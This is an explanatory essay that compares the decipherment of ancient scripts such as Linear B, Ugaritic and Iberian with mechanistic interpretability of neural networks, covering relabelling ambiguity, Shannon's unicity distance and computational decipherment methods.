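# Deciphering unread scripts as a model for interpreting neural networks without a labelled key

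## What does it mean to read a code without a key?

Decipherment means working out how to read a script that nobody alive can read. Scholars have deciphered Egyptian hieroglyphs, several kinds of cuneiform and the Linear B tablets of Bronze Age Greece, but at least a dozen other scripts and languages remain undeciphered. In the much younger field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to find out what the numbers represent inside artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image recognisers. Ancient scripts and the internal states of networks are both codes in the broad sense of systems of signs or states that carry information. Investigators in both fields have plenty of code but no key, meaning a table that gives the sound, word or meaning of each element.

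Deciphering a script and interpreting a network both differ somewhat from codebreaking, which deals with codes designed to keep outsiders from reading them. People design scripts to be read. A network's internal code develops without a designer, as training adjusts the network until its outputs are good and keeps whatever code helps produce them.

### Four situations

In *Records, Writing, and Decipherment*, Gelb sorted decipherments by whether the scholar already knows the writing system and whether they already know the language. A language counts as known here if the scholar has vocabulary or texts in it or in a close relative.

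If a scholar knows both the script and the language, there is nothing to decipher. For example, some Phoenician and Sumerian survives in Greek letters, and scholars study these texts for what the spelling shows about pronunciation.

Ugaritic is the classic case of an unknown script whose language was effectively known. Excavators at Ras Shamra in Syria found the first tablet in May 1929. The language was new to them, but it was close enough to Hebrew, Phoenician and Aramaic for the script to be deciphered, as Adiego (2024) recounts in *Deciphering a Writing System*. Charles Virolleaud, who published the tablets, noticed that a group of signs on an object also appeared in the first line of a tablet, with one extra sign in front. He guessed that the tablet was a letter, that the group was a person's name, and that the extra sign meant "to". In West Semitic languages "to" is *la*, so he read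 the sign as *l*. He then looked for Semitic words containing *l*. Hans Bauer, working separately, started from the same sign, and a complete decipherment was in print by 1932.

Etruscan is the reverse, a known script with an unknown language. Its alphabet resembles early Greek ones, and Eva Fiesel settled practically the last doubtful letter in 1936. A specialist can therefore read an Etruscan inscription aloud but can't translate much of it. Scholars understand even less of Iberian, from pre-Roman Spain. They can pick out personal names but understand virtually no inscription, including those in Greek letters.

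The script, language and purpose of the Phaistos Disc, a one-off object from Crete, are all unknown. Suggestions about its contents have included an erotic poem.

These categories describe what the scholar knows, and the scholar can be mistaken. Michael Ventris assumed that the language of Linear B was something like Etruscan, and he gave that up only when his own results kept coming out as Greek, which led to his decipherment in 1952. Knowing the language also does not guarantee that a script can be read. Rongorongo, the script of Easter Island, very probably records an older form of Rapanui, which islanders still speak, but nobody can read the script.

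A bilingual, one text in both the unread script and a readable one, can help with the script, the language or both. It supplies the script's sound values mostly through names, because people usually keep a name's sound rather than translate it. Helmut Bossert worked out half the alphabet of Side, a city in southern Anatolia, from some coins and two inscriptions with Greek versions. For Etruscan, scholars need meanings rather than sound values, and they had high hopes of the Etruscan–Phoenician text found at Pyrgi in 1964. Its two versions cover similar matters but are not close translations of each other, and the find mostly confirmed what Etruscan specialists already thought. A bilingual for the Phaistos Disc would have to supply both sound values and meanings.

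Texts in two languages on the same object are not always translations of each other. Two gravestones with text in Egyptian and Carian, a language of south-western Anatolia, were probably reused, and the two texts name different people. On another object, the Egyptian text means "May Horus give life", and the Carian text is only the name of the person who was to receive life.

Bilingual texts are one example of what can be called anchors, which are facts from outside the code that tie some part of it to something already understood. Virolleaud's *la* was another. Adiego doubts that anyone can decipher a script that records an unknown language unless there is clear outside support of this kind, partly because there would be no way to check the result.

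### What a decipherer can recover

*Methods of Decipherment* (1975) describes the discovery of the key as a brief moment between two much longer stretches of routine work, though popular accounts dwell on it. The work yields several kinds of results, some much easier to get than others.

Reading a code without a key starts with the inventory of signs, which can be hard to establish, since two marks may be different signs or the same sign in two people's handwriting. Scholars once took Carian writing for a mixture of alphabet and syllabary because it seemed to have so many signs. Then Bossert found only 27 different letters in a new inscription of some 240 characters. For Proto-Elamite, a script from Iran around 3000 BCE, the inventory remains very uncertain, and *Applications of Natural Language Processing to Archaeological Decipherment* (2023) describes using neural networks to evaluate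 competing versions of it. A firm count gives a rough hint about the type of script, because alphabets generally need fewer signs than syllabaries, and syllabaries far fewer than systems with signs for whole words. But the ranges overlap, since a syllabary for Hawaiian would need only 45 signs and the Avestan alphabet has 53.

A decipherer can often infer the reading direction from the layout, for instance from a last line that stops short on one side. Word boundaries are easy to find if the writers marked them. Olav Gerhard Tychsen and Friedrich Münter recognised a slanted wedge in Old Persian cuneiform as a word divider before anyone could read the script. Without such a mark, the decipherer has to infer the breaks from recurring sequences of signs.

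The next step is to sort signs into classes. In Linear B, Alice Kober found sets of words that began alike but differed in their final signs, which suggested grammatical endings. Ventris built on this with a grid in which signs in the same row presumably shared a consonant and signs in the same column a vowel. Adiego calls the grid "mute". Ventris could tell that two signs began with the same consonant, but not which one. This is relabelling ambiguity, meaning that the signs' values can be exchanged without changing the patterns among the signs.

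Ventris got the sound values from outside the script. He borrowed *na* and *ti* from two similar-looking signs in the Cypriot syllabary, which scholars could already read. The sign that shared a consonant with *na* and a vowel with *ti* then had to be *ni*. On tablets from Crete, this sign came third in a four-sign word beginning with a pure vowel. Ventris guessed that the word was *a-mi-ni-so*, Amnisos, the port of Knossos, which gave him *so*. He could then derive *no* from the grid and read another word as *ko-no-so*, Knossos. A few outside facts were enough to produce further values because the signs were already sorted into classes that shared a consonant or a vowel. Borrowing values from similar-looking signs was still risky. For a century, the assumption that Greek-looking Carian letters must have Greek values had blocked all progress with Carian.

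Decipherers usually work out meanings last, but not always. Hittite scribes always wrote "son" with a single word-sign, so modern readers know what the word meant but not how it sounded. Before he had assigned a sound to any sign, Georg Friedrich Grotefend worked out that two Old Persian inscriptions followed the formula "[name], great king, king of kings", with Darius named in one and Xerxes in the other. Nobody could test that reading until the sound values were available.

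Adiego considers the extreme case of an imaginary script made up only of word-signs. A decipherer could assign every sign a meaning and produce texts that made sense, but that sense would come from the assigned meanings. Using it as evidence for those meanings would be circular, so Adiego concludes that such a script would be indecipherable.

### Activations, neurons and features

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called an activation. In a large model, the list has thousands of entries, and researchers call each position in it a neuron. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) print one such list for a sentence next to the sentence's grammatical tree. The list begins 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763, and has no visible trace of a subject or a verb.

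Many researchers work on the assumption that an activation is a sum of lists of numbers, one for each concept present. In a two-neuron example from McCoy and colleagues, *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], so *dogs jump* is [2.6, 1.5]. Both words contribute to each number in the sum, and *dogs* corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed proportion between the two neurons. Researchers usually use "feature" to mean a direction that represents one property of the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more widely, for any geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and affects the behaviour connected with it, because some concepts do not seem to lie along a single direction.

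Some neurons come close to representing a single feature, such as "blue", which makes them easier to interpret. Many others respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to a human observer. These neurons are called polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions are spaced evenly around a circle, with A at [1, 0], B at [−0.5, 0.87] and C at [−0.5, −0.87]. The first neuron's value is −0.5 for both B and C, so it cannot distinguish them on its own, but the two neurons together can identify any one of the three features. If all three occur at once, they add up to [0, 0], the same as if none were present. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time. With thousands of neurons, a great many directions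 can be almost at right angles to one another, and they interfere much less.

Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is not an established fact about large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to represent each feature separately, so observing one does not prove that the network had too few neurons.

### The comparison

The decipherer's list carries over to networks reasonably well, with one awkward row.

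| In a script | Nearest task in a network |
|---|---|
| Inventory of signs | Finding the features, that is, deciding which directions count as separate units |
| Reading direction | Largely given: researchers know the order of the layers and of the input |
| Word boundaries | Working out which features belong together in one structure |
| Classes of signs | Grouping features that behave alike or fill the same role |
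| Sound values | Linking a feature to the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes |
| Meanings | Labelling the feature in words |

The inventory of units is, if anything, harder to settle for a network than for Carian. Some layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives some reason to treat individual neurons as units. The main channel of a language model, the running total to which every layer adds its result, has no such operation. Rotating that whole space and adjusting the layers to match changes the value of every neuron in it but leaves the computation the same. Researchers therefore look for features with other tools, mainly sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time.

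A full inventory would not be enough either. If an activation were a plain sum of words, *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* would produce the same numbers. McCoy and colleagues instead treat each word as bound to a role such as subject or object. When they replaced the activations of several language models with approximations built this way, the models' behaviour changed little.

The comparison is awkward in the row for sound, because a feature has no pronunciation. This makes networks uncomfortably similar to Adiego's script of pure word-signs, where a reading makes sense because the reader chose meanings that fit together. But researchers can test a reading of a network in one way that a dead script doesn't allow, by changing an activation and observing what happens to the output.

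It is also unclear which of Gelb's four situations applies to a network. If its features match things people have words for, the researcher is in roughly Virolleaud's position, with an unknown script and a familiar language. But Barez and colleagues allow for concepts with no natural human description, and for those the language is unknown too. Researchers also have the input that produced each activation, often in plain English. This resembles a very long bilingual text, except that it pairs whole passages with whole activations and does not match words to features. An activation in a language model also has to help predict the next word, so part of its content may continue the input, as the Carian name follows the Egyptian blessing.

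If the patterns in a script cannot give its values, can the patterns in a network give the meanings of its units? Philosophers have asked a similar question for decades. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could get their meaning from anything other than more meaningless symbols, and compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) applies the point to patterns of word use, which can show that two words have similar meanings but not what those meanings are.

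Few authors who interpret neural networks draw on decipherment, and the two literatures rarely cite each other. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) borrows the name of the Rosetta Stone for a method that matches neurons across image networks without human labels. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) interprets the internal code of networks by analogy with natural language, but one that people already speak.

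The closest match is an online essay, *syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, which imagines a complete encyclopaedia of the world in Linear A, the undeciphered script of Minoan Crete. The encyclopaedia would be nearly useless on its own, but adding a short bilingual text would make all of it readable. A reader replied that with enough Linear A the bilingual would be unnecessary, because the encyclopaedia describes a world we share. That argument still relies on a fact from outside the code, which is that the world is shared. How much this fact helps must depend on how much text there is and how similarly the code and our own language describe things. A network can produce far more text than Crete is ever likely to yield.

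## How much text is enough when the language is known?

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the Bell Labs mathematician Claude Shannon gave a formula for how much text a codebreaker needs to solve a cipher in a known language. An ancient script that records a known language poses much the same problem, with the sound values of the signs as the key.

### The unicity distance

Shannon illustrated the idea with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet and so has only 26 keys. The hidden text, which he picked by opening a book at random, began "creases to". He calculated the probability of each of the 26 readings after each successive letter. After three letters, four readings still had a fair chance. After four letters, only two remained, and the wrong one had a probability of 0.63 against 0.37 for the right one, but the fifth letter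 eliminated it.

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with its counterpart in a shuffled alphabet, so it has 26! keys (26 × 25 × 24 × ... × 1), or about 4 × 10^26. Shannon's measure of uncertainty about the key, H(K), is log2(26!), or about 88 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options.

The codebreaker can reduce this uncertainty because languages are redundant. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log2(26) = 4.7 bits. English letters carry much less, since *u* nearly always follows *q* and most strings of letters are not English. A common modern estimate is about 1.5 bits per letter, which makes the redundancy of English, D, about 3.2 bits per letter.

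A rough count then gives the formula. There are 2^(4.7N) strings of N letters, and about 2^(1.5N) of them are plausible English. A wrong key turns the ciphertext into what is in effect a random string, which has a chance of 2^(−3.2N) of being plausible English. With 2^88 keys to try, the expected number of wrong keys that produce plausible English is about 2^(88 − 3.2N). Each extra letter of ciphertext divides this number by about nine. It falls to one when

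N = H(K) / D = 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

Shannon called this length the unicity distance. Normally only one key fits a text much longer than this, but many keys fit a much shorter one, so a codebreaker who finds a readable solution to a short text has no good reason to think it is the right one. Shannon recommended comparing a text's length with the unicity distance when judging other people's solutions, and mentioned the ciphers that enthusiasts had found in Shakespeare.

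He himself put the redundancy of English at 0.7 decimal digits per letter, or about 2.3 bits, which would give 38 letters. But a short message doesn't contain every letter of the alphabet and so doesn't use the whole key. After correcting for this, he got about 27 letters. That agreed with experience, since 30 letters nearly always had a single solution and 20 letters usually had several that were easy to find. The modern calculation comes close to 27 partly by luck, because it uses a higher redundancy and leaves out the correction.

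The formula depends on several idealisations:

- The codebreaker knows what kind of cipher it is, and all its keys are equally likely.
- Possible messages fall into two groups, one whose members are all about equally likely and one so unlikely that the codebreaker can ignore it.
- Wrong keys produce random strings. This is false for ciphers that only reorder the letters, because every key then gives the normal letter frequencies of English.
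- The text contains no copying errors.

The textbook *Cryptography* adds that the estimate may be inaccurate for short texts, which are often all that a decipherer has.

Shannon also assumed unlimited time. A machine that tried a million keys per second would need about 6 × 10^12 years on average to break a simple substitution cipher. People can solve such ciphers with a pencil because they can test one piece of the key at a time, such as whether a sign is common enough to be *e*. If every test halved the number of remaining keys, about 88 tests would be enough. The unicity distance is how much text is needed to determine the answer, but finding that answer may still be hard.

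Ancient scripts usually have larger keys than a 26-letter alphabet. There are 80! ways to match 80 signs to 80 known syllables, so specifying one takes about 395 bits, more than four times as many as for the alphabet.

### Thousands of languages, or none

A decipherer who doesn't know which language a script records needs only a little more text, provided the language is one of many for which good statistics exist. Shannon proved that when a message could be in any of several languages, the average uncertainty grows by no more than the uncertainty about the language itself. If a decipherer had a statistical model of each of the roughly 7,000 languages spoken today and no idea which was the right one, this would add at most log2(7,000), or about 13 bits. At 3.2 bits per letter, about four more letters of text make up for that.

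Without any model of the language, however, D is unknown and the formula can't be used. One of Shannon's examples helps explain why more text would not solve the problem. He considered a language with two letters, 0 and 1, where 0 has a probability of one third and 1 of two thirds, and a cipher that may or may not swap them. A codebreaker who knows these probabilities can tell whether the letters were swapped by seeing which sign is more common. But if the codebreaker knows only that one letter is twice as common as the other, and not which, no amount of text will show whether the cipher swapped them. This is relabelling ambiguity again. Frequencies reveal the values of signs only if the decipherer already knows which letters or sounds have those frequencies.

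If a language's letters are all equally likely and independent, its redundancy D is zero. Shannon showed that intercepted text then never reduces a codebreaker's uncertainty about the key, even if the codebreaker knows the language's statistics perfectly. He also thought that any probabilities a codebreaker assigned in advance to messages between Martian invaders would be too uncertain to mean anything. Some would-be decipherers have nevertheless applied the unicity distance to the Indus signs, whose language is unknown.

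Text is plentiful with neural networks, but researchers may lack an equivalent of Shannon's statistics for English. Such statistics would describe how often the network's concepts occur, and in what combinations, without being derived from the activations.

### Fitting a key to a text

Kevin Knight and Kenji Yamada turned this reasoning into a working method in *A Computational Approach to Deciphering Unknown Scripts* (1999). They tested it on modern scripts while pretending not to know how to read them. Their noisy-channel method treats writing as a channel that turns a sequence of sounds into a sequence of signs, somewhat unpredictably. The decipherer sees only the signs and tries to recover the sounds. For Spanish, the procedure was as follows.

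1. **Build a language model.** Knight and Yamada counted how often each group of three sounds occurs in Spanish. The counts give the probability of each sound after any two others, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability P(s) of a whole sequence of sounds s.
2. **Set up a table for the key.** The table holds the probability that a given sound produces a given sign. At the start, every sound is equally likely to produce any sign, with a probability of about 0.033 each.
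3. **Fit the table to the text.** The probability of the written text c is the sum of P(s) × P(c | s) over every possible sequence of sounds, where P(c | s) comes from the table. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation, or EM, adjusts the table to increase this sum.
4. **Read the text.** With the finished table, the program finds the most probable sequence of sounds behind the signs.

EM divides the count for each sign among its possible sounds in proportion to their probabilities. If readings in which a certain sign stands for *a* have 80% of the total probability under the current table, and readings in which it stands for *o* have 20%, the algorithm adds 0.8 to its count for that sign as *a* and 0.2 to its count for that sign as *o*. After doing this for every sign in the text, it turns the counts into a new table and starts again. No round makes the text less probable. There are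 too many possible readings to list, but the program can sum their probabilities without listing them because each sound in the model depends only on the two before it.

The "ancient document" was the first page of *Don Quixote*. Knight and Yamada sent the program's readings to a speech synthesiser and played them to Spanish speakers. Before any fitting, the result was babble. After one round, it sounded like Spanish made of unfamiliar words, and after 15 rounds the listeners could readily understand it. The program identified 96% of the sounds correctly. Most of its mistakes came from assuming that each sound has exactly one sign, so it read the *ch* in *Mancha* as two sounds.

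For syllabic writing, Knight and Yamada used Japanese kana, which has about 80 signs, and measured directly how much text the method needed.

| Sentences of kana | Sounds read correctly |
|---|---|
| 200 | 99% |
| 100 | 97.5% |
| 50 | 96.2% |
| 20 | 82.2% |
| 5 | 48.5% |

The researchers expected a less steep fall if the program also knew some Japanese words or grammar. In Shannon's terms, a better language model makes more of the redundancy usable, so less text is enough. Chinese was much harder. In a text of 1,900 phrases and sentences with 2,113 different characters, the program got only 22% of syllables right. That beat the 3.2% it would have scored by always answering *de*, but the output was still incomprehensible. Many characters were too rare for their context to reveal much, and the researchers had to simplify the language model to keep the computation manageable.

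A program with a weak language model can also fail on a text well past the unicity distance. *Unsupervised Analysis for Decipherment Problems* (Knight, Nair and colleagues, 2006) tested a similar program on a simple substitution cipher of 417 English letters, about 15 times the unicity distance. With a model of letter pairs, it made 68 errors. The researchers cut these to 10 by using a larger sample of English, groups of three letters instead of two, better estimates for rare combinations, and a final reading step that gave more weight to the substitution table than to the language model. The ciphertext stayed the same, and most of the changes improved the program's model of English.

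The same group built models of 80 languages from translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and used each to decipher an enciphered passage of *Don Quixote*. Spanish came first and gave the opening words correctly. On their measure of fit, where lower is better, Spanish scored 166.3, Galician 168.8, Portuguese 169.1, Kurdish 169.3 and English 179.2. The Kurdish version was gibberish beginning "xwelawe berga mas", yet it scored almost as well as the Portuguese. The method produces a best reading in any language it is given, so the existence of a reading proves very little. A proposed decipherment should do clearly better than a language-swap control, in which the same method is run with an unrelated language.

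Knight and colleagues also ran the program without any language model, only to label each Spanish letter as a vowel or a consonant. It sorted the letters into the right two groups but swapped their labels. The labels came out right once the researchers added some general facts about how human languages build syllables.

Their last experiment bears on Adiego's imaginary script of pure word-signs, which he judged indecipherable. The researchers counted how often each pair of seven Arabic country names occurred in the same sentence of Arabic text. They did the same for the English names in English text, then had the program match the two sets without using spelling. When the program started from a uniform table of probabilities, it got stuck at once, with the same probabilities for every name. When it started from a single random table, it got four countries right. With 40 or more random starts,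 keeping the one that made the text most probable, it always got all seven right. This recovers the meanings of word-signs without any sounds, but the program was given the seven possible answers and texts in both languages about the same world.

### Ugaritic and Linear B

Real decipherers often know only a relative of the hidden language. *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment* (Snyder, Barzilay and Knight, 2010) applied the noisy-channel method to Ugaritic, with Hebrew as the known language. The method matched 22 of the 30 Ugaritic letters to the correct Hebrew letters, but it found the correct Hebrew word for only 29% of the Ugaritic words that have a Hebrew cognate, meaning a word with the same origin.

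They designed their own program to use word structure as well as letters. Their toy example is a language much like English, written with numerals instead of letters. The words 15234 and 1525 both start with 152 but end in -34 and -5. Someone who knows English might guess that these endings are *-ed* and *-s*, so 3 is *e*, 4 is *d* and 5 is *s*. The word 4352 is then *des* plus an unknown letter, presumably *desk*, which makes 2 a *k*. The first two words must be *asked* and *asks*.

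The program did something similar statistically. It split each Ugaritic word into a prefix, a stem and a suffix, looked for a Hebrew counterpart for each, and favoured solutions in which each letter had only one or two counterparts. It matched 29 of the 30 letters, and the one it missed was very rare. It also found the right Hebrew word for 60.4% of the Ugaritic words that have Hebrew cognates. Words with cognates make up less than a third of the Ugaritic vocabulary, so the program translated under a fifth of it.

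Snyder and colleagues gave their program a good deal of knowledge from outside the tablets. They assumed that the script was an alphabet and that Hebrew was a close relative. They supplied a clean transcription with the words already separated, and a dictionary of biblical Hebrew marked up with parts of speech, prefixes and suffixes. They also set up the model to account for Ugaritic having eight more letters than Hebrew. But the program had no access to the objects themselves, which had helped the human decipherers. Hans Bauer guessed correctly that a word on an axe from Ras Shamra meant "axe", though he got the sounds wrong and Edouard Dhorme corrected them.

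Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, did not use the Hebrew grammar. Their program alternates between two steps. It first uses the current pairing of words to train a neural network to turn words of the lost language into words of the known one, character by character. An optimisation procedure then pairs the words again to minimise the differences between the network's output and the known words, while limiting how many partners each word can have. On Ugaritic, the program found the right Hebrew word for 65.9% of the words with cognates. When the researchers removed every word without a cognate from both lists, the figure rose to 93.5%. A decipherer could not remove those words, because knowing which words have cognates requires a finished decipherment.

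In the same paper, Luo, Cao and Barzilay report the first automatic decipherment of Linear B. They took 919 Linear B words and their Greek equivalents from a modern lexicon and removed the pairings. Their program restored 84.7% of the pairs. In a harder version, the Greek list contained only 455 proper nouns, including names of places, gods and people, and about half of the Linear B words had no match in it. The program found the right name in 67.3% of cases. This version imitates the role of place names in Ventris's decipherment, but the program had a large advantage because, unlike Ventris, it was given Greek from the start, along with separated words, a settled list of signs and a rule reflecting that one Linear B sign usually corresponds to two Greek letters. Scholars had also already deciphered all of the Linear B words it was given.

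Knowledge of how languages change was as necessary as knowledge of Hebrew. One part of the program penalised pairings that changed the order of the characters, and another tied each character of the output closely to the matching character of the input. Removing either part reduced the score on Ugaritic from 65.9% to zero, and removing the procedure for pairing words reduced it to 8.6%.

### Texts without word breaks

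Many undeciphered texts do not separate words consistently, and their closest known relative is uncertain. *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior* (Luo, Hartmann and colleagues, 2020) addresses both problems. Its program searches unbroken text for stretches that could be versions of words in a known language and leaves the rest unmatched. The program relies on general facts about sounds. For example, *b* and *p* are similar, so one can easily turn into the other over time, while *k* is unlikely to turn into *m*. Languages also rarely lose a sound altogether.

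The researchers tested the program on Gothic, an extinct Germanic language that specialists can read. They tried three known languages and varied how many Gothic letters had known sound values. In one condition, they gave the program the sound values of seven letters that closely resemble Latin or Greek ones. The table gives the share of cases in which the program's ten best matches included the correct one, with no word breaks supplied.

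| Known language | No letters known | Seven letters known | All letters known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-Germanic | 82% | 75% | 86% |
| Old Norse | 21% | 40% | 60% |
| Old English | 5% | 20% | 50% |

The score depended heavily on the choice of known language, although all three were Germanic. Proto-Germanic somewhat inflates the score, because linguists reconstructed this ancestor partly from Gothic itself. Supplying seven known letters did not help with Proto-Germanic but quadrupled the score with Old English. Known letters seem to help most when the known language is a poor fit, as it usually is for undeciphered scripts. On Ugaritic, with word breaks supplied, the program's first choice was right for 77.8% of the words with Hebrew cognates.

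To identify a lost language's closest relative, the researchers ran the program with several candidates and compared how much of the text it could match at each level of confidence. A close relative should let the program match more of the text with more confidence. Proto-Germanic was the best match for Gothic, and Hebrew was the best match for Ugaritic. The comparison also included Spanish, Arabic, Hungarian, Turkish, Latin and Basque, with word lists of similar size so that a longer list would not have an advantage.

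For Iberian, no candidate stood out. Basque did slightly better than the others, which the researchers attribute to its similar sounds and perhaps a few number words. The result agrees with the prevailing view that Iberian has no known living relative. It is useful mainly because the same test identified the right relatives for Gothic and Ugaritic, but it can't rule out a relative that was not among the candidates.

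The program did better with Iberian personal names. A Roman bronze inscription granting citizenship to Iberian soldiers records many of their names in Latin spelling, and specialists have identified some of them in Iberian texts. Given 64 name elements in Latin form as its known vocabulary, the program ranked the correct match among its top ten in 60% of cases, or 75% when it was also given the accepted sound values of the Iberian signs. Scholars derived those values partly from coins with bilingual inscriptions. The experiment therefore recovered matches that scholars had already made, using evidence they had already found, and it did not help explain the rest of any inscription.

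### Chatbots and recent claims

All these programs were built for decipherment. General-purpose language models at first did poorly even on textbook ciphers. In *CipherBank* (2025), a set of classical cipher problems, advanced models of the time scored only 45.14. *Rashid* (2026) reports a test closer to decipherment. Researchers gave 150 texts in Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish, each disguised by a substitution cipher, to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They asked it to identify the language and cipher type, decipher the text and translate it. The model could not do this, though it often identified Polish correctly. It often translated the word meanings supplied with the task into the language it had chosen, without working on the cipher.

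This result comes from one prompt and a model that newer ones have replaced. It doesn't show a limit on machine decipherment, because EM programs have been breaking substitution ciphers for two decades when given enough text and a model of the language. A current language model that can run code could write such a program. AI is also breaking historical ciphers, judging by Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*.

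Claims about undeciphered scripts are harder to assess. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (December 2026) reported that researchers dispute a new preprint claiming to decode the Indus language. Earlier that year, Tom Di Mino, an AI engineer and amateur linguist, announced that he had deciphered Linear A, which he reads as an extinct Semitic language. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (June 2026), by a blogger who knows him socially, said that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim.

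Linear A shares about 60 signs with Linear B, so scholars can guess how much of it sounded, but another 13 signs have no accepted values. Scholars still have not agreed on what the language is, and an earlier Semitic reading, published by Cyrus Gordon in 1957, won little support. Di Mino's main insight came from a group of prayer inscriptions that follow a formula. A good check would be a held-out test, applying his readings unchanged to inscriptions he did not use to find them. For comparison, someone should also try equally hard to read the prayers in a non-Semitic language.

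## What can be recovered when the language is unknown?

Without a known language, a decipherer has only the patterns among the signs, and those patterns fit many keys equally well. Suppose three words survive: ▲●, ▲●■ and ◆●■. The sign ● occurs three times, ▲ and ■ twice each, and ◆ once. The pairs ▲● and ●■ occur twice each, and ◆● once.

One scholar reads ▲ as *ka*, ● as *ni*, ■ as *so* and ◆ as *te*, which gives the words *ka-ni*, *ka-ni-so* and *te-ni-so*. A second scholar swaps the values of ▲ and ■ and reads *so-ni*, *so-ni-ka* and *te-ni-ka*. Every count stays the same because the inscriptions are the same. The four values can be assigned to the four signs in 4! = 24 ways, and we cannot use the counts to choose between them. A thousand more words would make the counts more precise, but we still could not use them to choose.

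Relabelling ambiguity affects every statistic that does not depend on the signs' names, even elaborate ones such as how well each sign predicts the next or how far a computer can compress the text. A decipherer cannot use such a statistic to choose between assignments of values without comparing it with something outside the corpus. For instance, knowing that many words in the language began with *ka* and few with *so* would make the first reading more likely.

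Some facts about the three words are true whatever the signs' values are. Both ▲ and ◆ come directly before ●, and ■ occurs only at the ends of words. Most of what scholars know about unread scripts is of this kind.

### Telling vowels from consonants

In the 1960s, the Soviet linguist Boris Sukhotin devised a simple algorithm for finding the vowels in an unknown alphabet. It relies on the tendency of vowels and consonants to alternate.

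1. For each letter, count how often it stands next to each other letter, in either order. Ignore doubled letters.
2. Treat every letter as a consonant at first. A letter's score is its number of contacts with consonants minus its number of contacts with vowels, so the starting score is simply its total number of contacts.
3. Move the letter with the highest score to the vowels. Its contacts now count against its neighbours instead of for them, so subtract two from a neighbour's score for each contact.
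4. Repeat step 3 until no remaining consonant has a score above zero.

The table shows the result for a corpus of two words, *salami* and *animal*.

| Letter | Contacts | Starting score | After moving *a* | After moving *i* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | l 3, m 2, n 1, s 1 | 7 | vowel | vowel |
| m | a 2, i 2 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| i | m 2, n 1 | 3 | 3 | vowel |
| l | a 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| n | a 1, i 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
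| s | a 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The letter *m* starts with a higher score than *i*, but two of its four contacts are with *a*, so its score drops to zero once the algorithm classifies *a* as a vowel. The algorithm then picks *i* and stops with the right answer.

With *potato* and *tomato*, the letter *t* has seven contacts and *o* has six, so Sukhotin's algorithm picks *t* as the first "vowel", followed by *m* and *p*. It ends with *t*, *m* and *p* in one group and *o* and *a* in the other, which is the correct division with the names swapped. Alternation separates the two groups but doesn't show which one contains the vowels. To decide that, the algorithm relies on a second general fact about languages, that the letter with the most contacts in a longer text is usually a vowel.

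General facts about languages provide evidence from outside the script, but they only narrow down the key. For a 26-letter alphabet with five vowels, knowing which letters are the vowels cuts the number of possible keys from 26! to 5! × 21!. That supplies about 16 of the 88 bits in the key, but doesn't identify which vowel is *a*. These facts also apply only if the signs spell out speech. The vowel-finding algorithm would also divide a list of alternating goods and quantities into two groups and label one of them "vowels".

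A program can learn to tell vowels from consonants by using data from many languages instead of relying on one or two rules. In *Unsupervised Consonant-Vowel Prediction over Hundreds of Languages*, Kim and Snyder (2013) used known languages and alphabets to find patterns shared by groups of similar languages, then applied those patterns to an alphabet treated as unknown. On average, their program classified 99% of letters correctly across 503 languages. The data came from Bible translations, 476 in the Latin alphabet, 26 in Cyrillic and one in Greek. The result is therefore strong evidence about alphabets that write their vowels in full, but weaker evidence about one like Ugaritic, which mostly leaves them out.

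### How Linear B got its values

Linear B has about 87 signs for syllables, so its decipherers needed finer classes than vowels and consonants. They got these from five groups of words that Alice Kober found, each with three forms that have different grammatical endings. Here are two of the groups, with the signs' modern catalogue numbers in place of their sounds.

| | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
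| Form 1 | 70-52-41-36 | 03-28-37-36 |
| Form 2 | 70-52-41-57 | 03-28-37-57 |
| Form 3 | 70-52-12 | 03-28-05 |

If a stem ends in a consonant and the ending starts with a vowel, a syllabic script has to write the two together in one sign. In the first word, signs 41 and 12 both fall at this join. They should share the consonant that ends the stem and differ in their vowels. The same goes for 37 and 05 in the second word. Signs 41 and 37 precede the same endings in their respective words, so they should share a vowel, and so should 12 and 05. This gives a small grid:

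| | Vowel X | Vowel Y |
|---|---|---|
| Consonant P | 41 | 12 |
| Consonant Q | 37 | 05 |

Kober called her table "the beginning of a tentative phonetic pattern". Ventris later quoted the phrase when he explained the origin of his grid, according to Palaima (2020). Kober also knew that the method could go wrong. For example, a reader who knew no English might notice that *heavy* and *heaven* begin alike and mistake their last letters for grammatical endings. Her papers did not make clear how she reached her discovery. Some 70 years later, Davis and Bronzo used her archive to reconstruct her route in *Deciphering Kober's Contribution to the Decipherment of Linear B*.

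A grid doesn't show how signs were pronounced, but it greatly reduces the number of possible keys. Take an idealised script with 12 consonants, five vowels and a sign for each of the 60 combinations. Without a grid, there are 60! ways to match signs to syllables, or about 8 × 10^81. With a perfect grid, the decipherer only has to match rows to consonants and columns to vowels, which leaves 12! × 5! possibilities, or about 57 billion. This reduces the uncertainty from 272 bits to 36. Each sign with a known value then gives the consonant for its whole row and the vowel for its whole column.

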